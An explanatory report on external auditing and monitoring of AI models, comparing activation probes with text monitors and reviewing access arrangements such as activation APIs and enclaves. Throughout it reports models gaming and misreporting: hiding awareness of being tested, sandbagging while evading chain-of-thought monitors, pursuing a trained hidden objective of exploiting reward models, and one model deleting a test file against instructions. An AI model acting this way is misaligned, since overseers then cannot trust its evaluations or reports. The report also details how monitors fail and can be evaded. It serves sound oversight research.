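The researchers then created three altered versions of every transcript as controls:

- **Paraphrased.** GPT-5.4 nano reworded the stories for the sycophancy task. In the pull-request task, the instructions had new wording and the tool result had a different data format.
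- **Serialized.** The words stayed the same, but the whole conversation became a single user message, with tags showing who had written each part.
- **System-prompted.** The words and turns stayed the same, but a note at the start told the model it was seeing a replay.

They trained a separate monitor for each version to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives the mean AUROC over five training runs.

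| Method | Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | Pull requests, Qwen3-14B | Pull requests, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Token-probability margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
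| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The monitor with the original computation beat all three controls every time, but its lead over the strongest control was only 0.004 to 0.014 before rounding. Changing the words usually lowered performance more. In the sycophancy task, the paraphrased control trailed the original by 0.067 to 0.102.

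Oldfield and colleagues compared the original with the three controls and the token-probability margin in all six columns, and the 95% confidence interval for the original's advantage was above zero in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved Gemma-4-12B, including the pull-request result where the margin came out ahead. The intervals may be too narrow because the five training runs reshuffled the same data.

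The researchers also measured performance at a fixed threshold with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For sycophancy, the original computation raised the F1 score by up to 0.04 over the strongest control. In the pull-request task, it made almost no difference.

Even the "original" results came from a replay, in which the researchers ran the exact recorded tokens back through the same model with matching software settings. This worked almost as well as using the live computation. A provider that keeps the full transcript and the weights could therefore later recover activations very close to the native ones.

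Native access helped more in cases where the model followed the hint under both wordings of the prompt, but without the hint would have given one answer to the original and the other to the paraphrase. These made up between 13% and 25% of the test cases, depending on the model and task.

Every method did worse on them. The token-probability margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor with the original computation had the highest mean AUROC on all four models in the sycophancy task, often with a much larger lead than it had overall. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why. One possibility is that the model was close to a tie in most of these cases, so a narrow margin no longer distinguished those where the hint had mattered.

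These results don't show how much an API customer loses, because all the controls ran on the target model's own weights, which the customer doesn't have. Switching to another model might reduce performance by far more than 0.014, or a stronger model reading the same text might make up the difference. The tasks were also much simpler than most agent work, with one-letter answers and reasoning disabled. The altered transcripts were therefore complete, whereas a customer replaying a real agent's run might be missing thousands of tokens of reasoning.

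Guan and colleagues did switch models, but they tested for harm that was visible in the text, and they didn't compare the replayed activations with the smaller models' own. Neither study scored the same agent runs in all three ways: from the agent's own activations, from another model's activations, and from the visible text. Researchers could make this comparison now with an open-weight agent by withholding its reasoning from the outside monitors.

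### What outsiders are likely to miss

Outsiders may lose little, on average, by not having access to the internals. In the tests above, text monitors beat probes on harmful replies and came within 0.01 AUROC of them on sabotage. McKenzie and colleagues' best text monitor also caught more high-stakes conversations than their best probe. A customer whose main concern is harmful actions has good reason to start with text monitors and rules on tool calls.

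But rare cases that leave no trace in the text barely affect an average. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 runs, and the text gives no sign of it in 20 of them. A text monitor that catches 95% of the others and none of those 20 still catches 93% overall. A perfect monitor for the 20 would add only two percentage points, even if those runs included the most serious cases. The number of such runs could also grow if a model learned to avoid text monitors by misbehaving in ways that leave no sign in the text.

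The denials in *Telling FIBS* are the best evidence that activations can help with such cases, but those results required much more than access to activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 training transcripts and built a probe that combines activations from six layers. They report that earlier probes had failed in a similar hidden-goal setting. They also deliberately trained the goals into their models, and goals that arise by accident might be harder to detect. Activations seem to be necessary for detecting lies like these, but a developer that has them could still miss such lies.

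Replaying the transcript through an open-weight model doesn't solve this problem either. If two closed models give the same denial in the same conversation, the open-weight model computes the same activations for both transcripts, apart from rounding, so no probe on it can show which model lied.

The accounts department can therefore protect the payment by checking the tool call, even if the agent has been deceived. It is much harder for the department to know whether the agent noticed something suspicious about an invoice but reported that everything was in order. An auditor has a similar problem with a model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

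## What access auditors ask for and why

Suppose an outside auditor tests the accounts department's agent. The auditor builds a website for an invented supplier, plants an instruction with a new account number on the site, and gives the agent an invoice to check. The agent ignores the instruction and leaves the payee record alone. It might do the same with a real supplier, or it might have taken more care than usual because it noticed that the supplier didn't exist and concluded that this was a test.

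The tool calls and the reply could look the same in both cases. This problem has become one of the main reasons auditors want to see a model's internals. To investigate it, an auditor may need to do much more than run one probe on one layer.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Casper and colleagues match kinds of access to the tests they allow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also discuss versions of a model with fewer safeguards. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) adds steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote this statement with AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies.

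| Access | What an auditor can test with it |
|---|---|
| Queries to the normal model | How often it fails on test cases, and whether hand-written or automated attacks work |
| Queries to a version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals and filters |
| Unedited reasoning text | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
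| Editing the reasoning | Whether thoughts about being tested change what the model does |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to give a different answer |
| Reading activations | Whether the model represents something it doesn't mention |
| Steering | Whether that representation affects its behaviour |
| Gradients | Whether it withstands stronger attacks than queries alone can find |
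| Fine-tuning | Whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back |
| Weights | All of the above, using the auditor's own software |

Token probabilities can save an auditor many repeated queries. Suppose a model would make a dangerous tool call in 1% of runs. An auditor who runs the same prompt 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If the choice depends on a single token, an auditor who can see the token probabilities can find the risk with one query.

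Gradients make the search for attacks faster. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a prompt and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change one of the 20. Without gradients, the attacker has to try them one at a time, while a single gradient calculation gives a rough ranking of them all. Auditors who can't get gradients from a closed model can instead develop attacks on an open model and then try them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. But this approach misses any attack that works only on the closed model.

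Fine-tuning shows whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training.

A company can grant many of these kinds of access separately. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without giving them its weights. Auditors also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built and tested the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

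### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues start from the point that queries can reveal a model's failures, but even a long run of successes provides little evidence about inputs nobody tried. The clearest example is a backdoor, where a particular phrase makes the model behave harmfully. An auditor who never types that phrase won't see the harmful behavior.

Testing a model only through queries can also make it look safer than it is. A developer that knows the test cases can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can't rely on asking the model why it gave an answer, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers. When an auditor does find a failure, the outputs give little indication of its cause, so the developer may only be able to train on that example and hope the fix generalises.

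Access to internals gives auditors other kinds of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing for sycophancy, such as whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for a pattern in its answers. With access to activations, the auditor can also check whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of neutral answers, but it isn't proof, because the activations might encode users' politics in a form the classifier can't detect.

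An auditor with internal access can also alter the activations directly to search for changes that make the model misbehave. Finding none gives stronger assurance than failing to find harmful prompts, since some failures are easier to trigger by changing activations than by changing prompts.

Casper and colleagues worry that weak audits could do harm by giving the public and regulators false confidence. They also say that deep access is necessary for a rigorous audit but doesn't guarantee one.

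Their paper is a review, so it doesn't compare auditors who examined the same model with different access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an exercise Anthropic ran in 2025 that came closer to such a comparison. The researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated it without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

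This result supports deeper access in general, but it is weaker evidence for access to activations. The successful teams also had the training data, and searching that data was one of the methods that worked. The teams had different members, too, and only one, the API team, lacked internal access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, it would be the API team a quarter of the time by chance.

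### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research's May 2026 statement rests on three claims: models can recognise tests, recognising a test can change how they behave, and they don't always mention that they've recognised it. If all three are true, text alone can't show how a model would behave in actual use.

Good evidence supports the first claim. Developers report that reasoning from their models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark included speculation that the model might be in a test.

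For the second claim, Apollo Research cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3, an earlier reasoning model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo doesn't explain in the statement why the two starting rates differ so much, but in both comparisons the rate was lower when those thoughts were present. An API customer can't run this experiment on a closed model because it requires editing the hidden reasoning, but it doesn't require access to activations.

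Activations become necessary with the third claim. To see why, suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate p in the rest and in real use. The auditor then observes

observed rate = (1 − r)p

If the true rate p is 2% and the model recognises half its tests, the auditor observes a rate of 1%. An auditor who knew r, the share of tests the model recognises, could correct for this by dividing by 1 − r. But if the model mentions being tested in only 5% of tests, an auditor who relies on the reasoning text to estimate r would put the true rate at 1.05%, just over half the actual figure.

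### Measuring what a model doesn't mention

The main evidence for the third claim comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had another AI system put the model through many invented situations, then removed the transcripts in which the scenario or system prompt mentioned tests or monitoring.

Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a language model that takes an activation and describes what it represents, to look for awareness of being tested that the model didn't express. The verbalizer read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before each response, where the model often stores information about what it will write next. Anthropic then graded the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was in a test, and separately graded the text for any mention of a test.

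In one conversation, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation. It never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives the full breakdown by turn:

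| | Model mentioned a test | Model did not mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer found awareness | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Verbalizer found no clear awareness | 0.8% | 92.4%, including 9.4% ambiguous |

The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, so unspoken awareness, at 6.5%, was about six times as common as spoken awareness. Apollo Research compares the 6.5% with 0.8% instead, which makes the ratio about eight. The verbalizer also missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test. In some of them, the model may have started to suspect a test only while it was writing, after the point the verbalizer read, but 7.6% still isn't a reliable total.

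As a check, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, its coding agent. The verbalizer found signs of test awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, which shows that it doesn't label every situation a test. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary programming contains few of the dramatic situations in the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

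Apollo Research also credits the result to a probe. But Anthropic took the percentages from the verbalizer and found that its probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic used the probe to choose examples that both methods flagged. The statement also cites a later Anthropic result, in which a verbalizer found unspoken awareness 16% of the time, without identifying the test.

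At the average rates for Mythos Preview, unspoken awareness would distort an audit only slightly. If the model had behaved perfectly in the 7.6% of turns with unspoken awareness, and the rest were typical of real use, the true rate of misbehaviour would be about 8% higher than the observed one, so 1% would become 1.08%. The distortion looks larger when whole conversations are counted, because the verbalizer found unspoken awareness somewhere in 28.7% of them. The same assumption would then turn 1% into 1.4%.

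The cases that matter most to Apollo Research may also differ from the average. Unspoken awareness was particularly common in scenarios where the model was threatened with shutdown or had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation. An auditor would use these scenarios to check whether people could lose control of a model. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others, but that comparison can't show how the model would have behaved without the awareness.

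### Steering the awareness away

Steering can test this more directly. Anthropic wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether an agent recognised that it was in a test, and averaged the differences in their activations to get a vector v. It then changed each activation x during a run to

x′ = x − 0.1v

after scaling v so that a strength of 1 matched the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. At strengths much above 0.1, the model began to produce strange text. Anthropic made two more vectors in the same way, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when watched. To check that the disturbance itself wasn't responsible for any change, it also steered with unrelated vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

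With the test-awareness vectors suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were also limited. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

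The experiment therefore supports the second claim, but the effect was weakest for the behaviours that Apollo Research is most concerned about. Another possible explanation is that a vector for "this is a test" overlaps with one for "this user is up to something", so suppressing it made the model more trusting. The unrelated vectors don't rule this out. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, so the size of the effect could be different in the released one.

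Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This assumption might be a sensible precaution for tests of deception, but the Mythos Preview results don't show that it is true.

### Less evidence in the reasoning text

Auditors could rely more on reasoning text if models kept writing down what they were thinking, but OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that this text is becoming less dependable. When OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection, it could sometimes perform badly on purpose in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but it still concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

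Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that usually sends activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. If Astra works this way, it could do more of its thinking without producing text. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention this design.

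Apollo Research says activations are harder to suppress through training than visible outputs. This is plausible, but its statement cites no experiment comparing the two.

### Equal access for outside evaluators

Apollo Research asks for access to at least the model's unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. It also asks that outside evaluators get access equally effective to what the company's own evaluators used. The company could refuse only if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative would support equally good tests.

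Under this rule, outsiders could have repeated Anthropic's steering experiment. Instead of handing over its vectors, Anthropic could offer a setting that suppresses test awareness, which Apollo Research calls a steerable endpoint. But an auditor who used only that setting would have to trust that Anthropic had found the right vector. To check, the auditor would need to read activations or build a vector independently.

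Parity would help outsiders verify a company's claims, but it is weak as a minimum standard because a company that did no internal work on activations would owe its auditors nothing. Companies that did more of this work would owe auditors more, which could discourage them from doing it. The separate minimum list partly solves this problem because it applies whatever the company does internally.

Other proposals tie access to how much confidence an audit should provide. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column gives their expectations as of January 2026.

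| Level | Duration | Main access to AI systems | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, reasoning text, token probabilities, safety filters on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | At least months | Grey-box access to key systems, with the ability to remove all safeguards | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
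| AAL-4 | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it mostly relies on the company's own statements for everything else. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 auditors could detect most attempts to hide problems, and their certificates would automatically become invalid after a significant change. AAL-4 is meant to work even when a company is actively trying to deceive its auditors, and could one day help governments verify a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

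The levels cover the whole company, including its staff and records, so they measure more than depth of access to a model. A company could let auditors read every activation and still fall short of AAL-2 if it refused interviews.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each linked to a kind of release. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a significant jump in capability, and white-box access would suit a step change. They pair each level with a matching amount of information about the model. They also treat time as a separate part of access, because a few days might not be enough for an auditor with access to activations to build and debug a test that uses them.

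These schemes don't make it clear when an auditor would get activations. Charnock and colleagues give "hidden neural activations" as an example of grey-box access, but also list activations under white-box access. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to use model internals to investigate deliberate underperformance, but don't specify in their table which internals. An auditor whose agreement specified only "grey-box access" could get activations from every layer or only token probabilities.

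### Objections to deeper access

Internal evidence may also mislead. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of the same unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, notes that the verbalizer may confabulate, giving a plausible description that doesn't match the activation. Anthropic is more confident when the same idea appears in descriptions of several tokens. But the awareness rates came from the token just before each response, so there was little opportunity to compare descriptions across tokens within a turn.

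Anthropic's tools also gave conflicting results. In one training task, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify any test files. The verbalizer's output suggested that the model was thinking about how someone would grade its work, although the model never wrote this. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but nothing about grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because signs of thinking about grading appeared across about 10% of the tokens, and it suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a grading feature. Anthropic didn't test whether these thoughts affected what the model did.

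Steering can also have surprising effects. Anthropic expected strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" to make the model search for passwords more often. Instead, the model often identified the task as unsafe and refused. An auditor who assumed that each feature promotes the behaviour it represents would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Auditors do best to treat an internal reading as a lead and test it in other ways. An auditor who finds signs of test awareness could steer the model's activations against it, make the scenario more realistic, and see whether the behaviour changes. This takes more access than reading activations alone.

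A different objection is that black-box tests are easier to standardise. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query a model. The same queries work on models with different designs, so auditors can compare companies and repeat the test after an update. The tests also require less technical skill and reveal less about the developer's methods. Probes lack these advantages, since further training can make them unreliable even on the same model.

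Cen and Alur also frame an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts by presuming that the system meets a requirement, or that it doesn't, and works out how much evidence would overturn that presumption. This helps the auditor decide when queries are enough. A large sample of decisions can show whether a hiring system exceeds a limit on how often it rejects one group compared with another, but more queries of the same kind won't show what an agent does when it thinks nobody is checking.

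Cen and Alur assume that an AI system behaves the same way in an audit as in practice, which may no longer be true of the most capable models. They point out that a company's human recruiters could hide their prejudices during an audit, whereas the results for an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is usually reasonable for software that scores job applications. But a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it can mislead an auditor as a recruiter could. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, so they and Casper and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor could use standard queries to compare models and use internals to check whether the models identified the queries as tests.

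Companies also have reason to worry about leaks and misuse. Charnock and colleagues warn that even token probabilities can help someone infer a model's size and parts of its design. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small part of the weights might be fairly safe, but sharing the products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model's parameters.

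Casper and colleagues reply that auditors may be less of a risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the danger further, but they take time to set up. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits might outweigh the risks, and note that companies already volunteer for external assessments. But companies give only limited access now, so their volunteering doesn't show that they would accept the risks of sharing activations and gradients.

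Finally, few people can use this kind of access well. Brundage and colleagues say that the pool of technical experts is small and that many of them own shares in the companies they might audit. They suggest barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit, but letting specialists take part if they disclose their shares. They expect that demand could eventually produce more auditors, as it did in product safety testing. A company would also need staff to set up the access and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this.

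Many of the people who argue for deeper access would benefit from it. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier developers on tests before release, and members of its staff co-wrote both *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and *Frontier AI Auditing*. They know from experience what auditors lack, but the agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it would be if different groups had reached the same view independently.

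## How access could be given without releasing the weights

A developer worried about leaks can give an assessor some access to its model's internals without handing over the model. The assessor can work on the developer's machines, use an API that returns activations, or submit a probe and receive only its scores. Both sides can also load their secrets into an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read.

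Assessors also have reason to keep their test cases and probes secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass the tests or evade the probes. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the conflict that results when an evaluation needs information that each side wants to keep from the other.

### Working on the developer's machines

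An on-site evaluation starts with an agreement on what the assessor may examine and what may leave the building. The developer loads the model on separate machines and gives the assessor an account or a monitored laptop. The assessor brings test cases and code, runs the agent, saves the useful activations and trains probes. The developer's staff then check the results for secrets before the assessor takes them away.

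Brundage and colleagues compare this kind of access to the "clean rooms" that companies use to examine each other's confidential data before a merger. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything the assessor opens, and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks.

These precautions mostly protect the developer. The test cases and the probe end up on computers that the developer controls, so the assessor has to trust the developer not to copy them. The assessor also can't easily tell whether those computers are running the model that customers use.

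In return, an assessor on site can follow up a puzzling result by reading another layer, steering the model or fine-tuning it, without waiting for the developer to build a new interface. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site evaluations to remote ones for security reasons. But they consider an international system of such visits unfeasible for now, because no global body oversees AI and governments may suspect foreign assessors of spying. They think voluntary visits could work in the meantime.

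On-site access suits audits better than live monitoring, because a probe that the assessor leaves behind needs someone to maintain it, and visits can be short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### An API for activations

Researchers can already access the activations of large open-weight models remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University. NDIF exists because these models are hard to run, even though they are easy to download. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of chip memory, which few university groups have.

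*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how the service works. The researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a free programming tool, which converts it into an "intervention graph", a list of calculations and the points where they connect to the model. Some connections copy values out of the model, and others write altered values back in. NDIF's servers run these calculations alongside the model and return only the values the researcher marked for saving.

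In one example, three lines of code set three internal values in Llama-3.1-8B to 10. With this change, the model completes the prompt "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, because each person's changes affect only that person's request. Running the calculations on the server also avoids sending activations back and forth. In tests by NDIF's developers, NDIF was much faster for interventions than Petals, which sends activations to the user's computer, where the user alters them and sends them back.

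According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator. NDIF hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European version that accepts the same kind of request.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a similar system, Garçon, which Anthropic built so that its own researchers could inspect and alter large models remotely. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher sends, so for safety each user needs a separate copy of the model, which takes a lot of hardware.

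NDIF offers no closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the same design while keeping their weights secret. A company would first have to restrict what users can read. NDIF can let users read almost any intermediate value because anyone can already download its models.

An activation API lets the developer keep the weights and the assessor keep the probe, but the developer sees every test prompt. A customer could also use the API for live monitoring. Its accounts department, for example, would receive activations with each tool call, run its own probe on them, and block the call if the score was too high. The department would have to download thousands of times more data than it does now.

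### Submitting a probe

The assessor can avoid most of that data transfer by sending the probe to the developer. A submission would contain the weights w, the number b, the layer to read and a rule for combining token scores. The developer's server would run the probe on each request and return a score, or just a flag when the score passed a threshold.

NDIF can already do this for open-weight models, because a probe is a small calculation and the researcher can choose to save only the result. The OpenAI and Anthropic API guides discussed earlier don't describe a service like this for closed models.

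Probe submission is the most practical of the four arrangements for live monitoring, but it doesn't give the assessor any activations to train on. The developer could instead accept a training program and labelled examples from the assessor, train the probe and report how well it did. This would make the probe's mistakes harder for the assessor to diagnose. For example, the assessor would have to think of submitting a banner with scrambled text to discover that a probe had learned to detect banners rather than malicious instructions.

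The assessor also has to trust the developer to run the probe on all the agreed traffic and return the true scores. A customer could check this by occasionally sending the agent a staged attack that the probe is known to catch. If no alarm comes back, something has gone wrong. The check works only if the developer can't tell the staged attacks from ordinary requests.

### Running the test in an enclave

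An enclave replaces some of this trust with hardware. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key built into the hardware. An attestation service checks the signature, and each side compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. Each side then sends the enclave its secrets, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

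Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI safety institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. It used stand-ins for the real secrets: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. The trial followed these steps:

1. Each side uploaded its secret asset and a fake version with the same format.
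2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the fake versions, then submitted it with rules about who could see the results.
3. Both sides reviewed the code, checked the enclave and signed their approval.
4. The model and the data went into the enclave, which ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. At that rate, an assessor who revised the code 50 times would spend about 22 hours getting permission, so it would make sense to do most of the debugging on the fake assets or on an open-weight model.

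The researcher could see the model's full architecture. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but it would for a secret model, and Trask and colleagues suggest using NNsight to hide the architecture. They also warn that a model spread across many chips could leak information through the timing of messages between the chips.

When Tlaie and Farrell wrote their paper in March 2025, it was unclear whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. In August 2026, Google announced a trial with a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the trial "double-blind" because the evaluators can't see the weights and Google can't see the test prompts.

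OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI tested it on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that makes AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware and its attestation to keep their prompts hidden from Google.

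Both accounts of the trial describe only prompts and responses, so it was a black-box test with much better secrecy. It also used Flash-Lite, which is a small model. The trial therefore doesn't show that outsiders can read a frontier model's activations in an enclave.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with an interface that would give assessors internal signals without the parameters, and a controlled exit that would limit how much information could leave. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. Tinfoil (2026) describes a collaboration with a researcher at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on a "proposed" architecture that includes activation capture and steering. Tinfoil sells enclave hosting, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

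Live monitoring would require the model that serves customers to run in an enclave too, or at least to send its activations to one. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for serving a model this way, to protect customers' data, the weights, or both. An outside probe could run in the same enclave, although every update to the probe would need approval.

| | On site | Activation API | Submitted probe | Enclave |
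|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, with an encrypted copy in the enclave |
| Who holds the probe | Both, in practice | Assessor | Both | Assessor, with an encrypted copy in the enclave |
| Who sees the test data | Both | Both | Both | Assessor |
| Who gets the results | Both | Assessor | Both | Whoever the agreement names |
| What the developer must trust | The assessor's discretion | Limits on what the API returns | Limits on probes and scores | The hardware and the approved code |
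| What the assessor must trust | That the model is the right one and nobody copies the tests | That the activations come from the right model | That the developer runs the probe faithfully | The hardware, the approved code and the identity of the model |
| Live monitoring | Only if the developer keeps the probe running | Possible for a customer's own traffic | Possible | Only if the live service uses enclaves |
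| Built so far | OpenAI has an on-site programme | NDIF and eDIF for open-weight models; Garçon inside Anthropic | Possible on NDIF for open-weight models | Prompts and responses on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; activation access is a proposal |

### Testing a deception probe on a closed agent

An outside group wants to know whether the accounts department's agent ever detects a problem with an invoice but reports that everything is in order. It plans to train a probe to identify such reports. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps would be much the same for any closed agent.

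The group first writes the scenarios. Each has an invoice and a supplier's website, which sometimes disagree. In some, the system prompt also pressures the agent, perhaps by telling it that the manager wants no delays. As in Mohsin and Rahman's collusion tests, the group needs runs where the agent is under the same pressure and still reports the discrepancy, so that the probe doesn't just detect the pressure.

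A false report isn't always a lie, because the agent may have overlooked the discrepancy. To label the runs properly, the group needs to see the hidden reasoning, at least for the training runs. If the discrepancy appears in the reasoning but the agent denies it in the report, the group can be fairly confident that the agent lied. If it never appears in the reasoning, the group might leave that run out.

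The group then tests its code on one of NDIF's open-weight models. The probe it trains there won't work on the closed model, but the exercise should expose bugs and bad scenarios before the group uses up its time with the developer.

The group gets the real training activations by going on site or using an activation API. It runs the agent on 600 training scenarios and, for each layer, averages the activations over the tokens of each final report. For the 60-layer model used earlier, these averages take up about 600 megabytes. Submitting a probe would be enough at this stage only if the developer agreed to do the training.

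Next, the group trains one probe per layer and compares them on 200 new runs. The best probe's score will somewhat overstate its accuracy. If all 60 probes were 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the best would score about 87% on 200 runs by luck. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the group still can't use these runs to report its final result. The group might also combine several layers, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did for their lie detector.

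The group sets the threshold using Gao's method on 300 more runs in which the agent was honest. That is just enough runs for a false-alarm limit of 1%. The threshold is the highest score from these runs. They should resemble the department's normal work, because a threshold based on unusually simple invoices would be too low for real ones.

The final test, ideally run in an enclave, uses 200 lies and 200 honest reports that the developer has never seen. If the probe catches 150 of the lies, its true detection rate on such cases is probably between 69% and 81%. The group also gives the same runs to a good text monitor, because the department doesn't need the probe if the text monitor catches the same lies.

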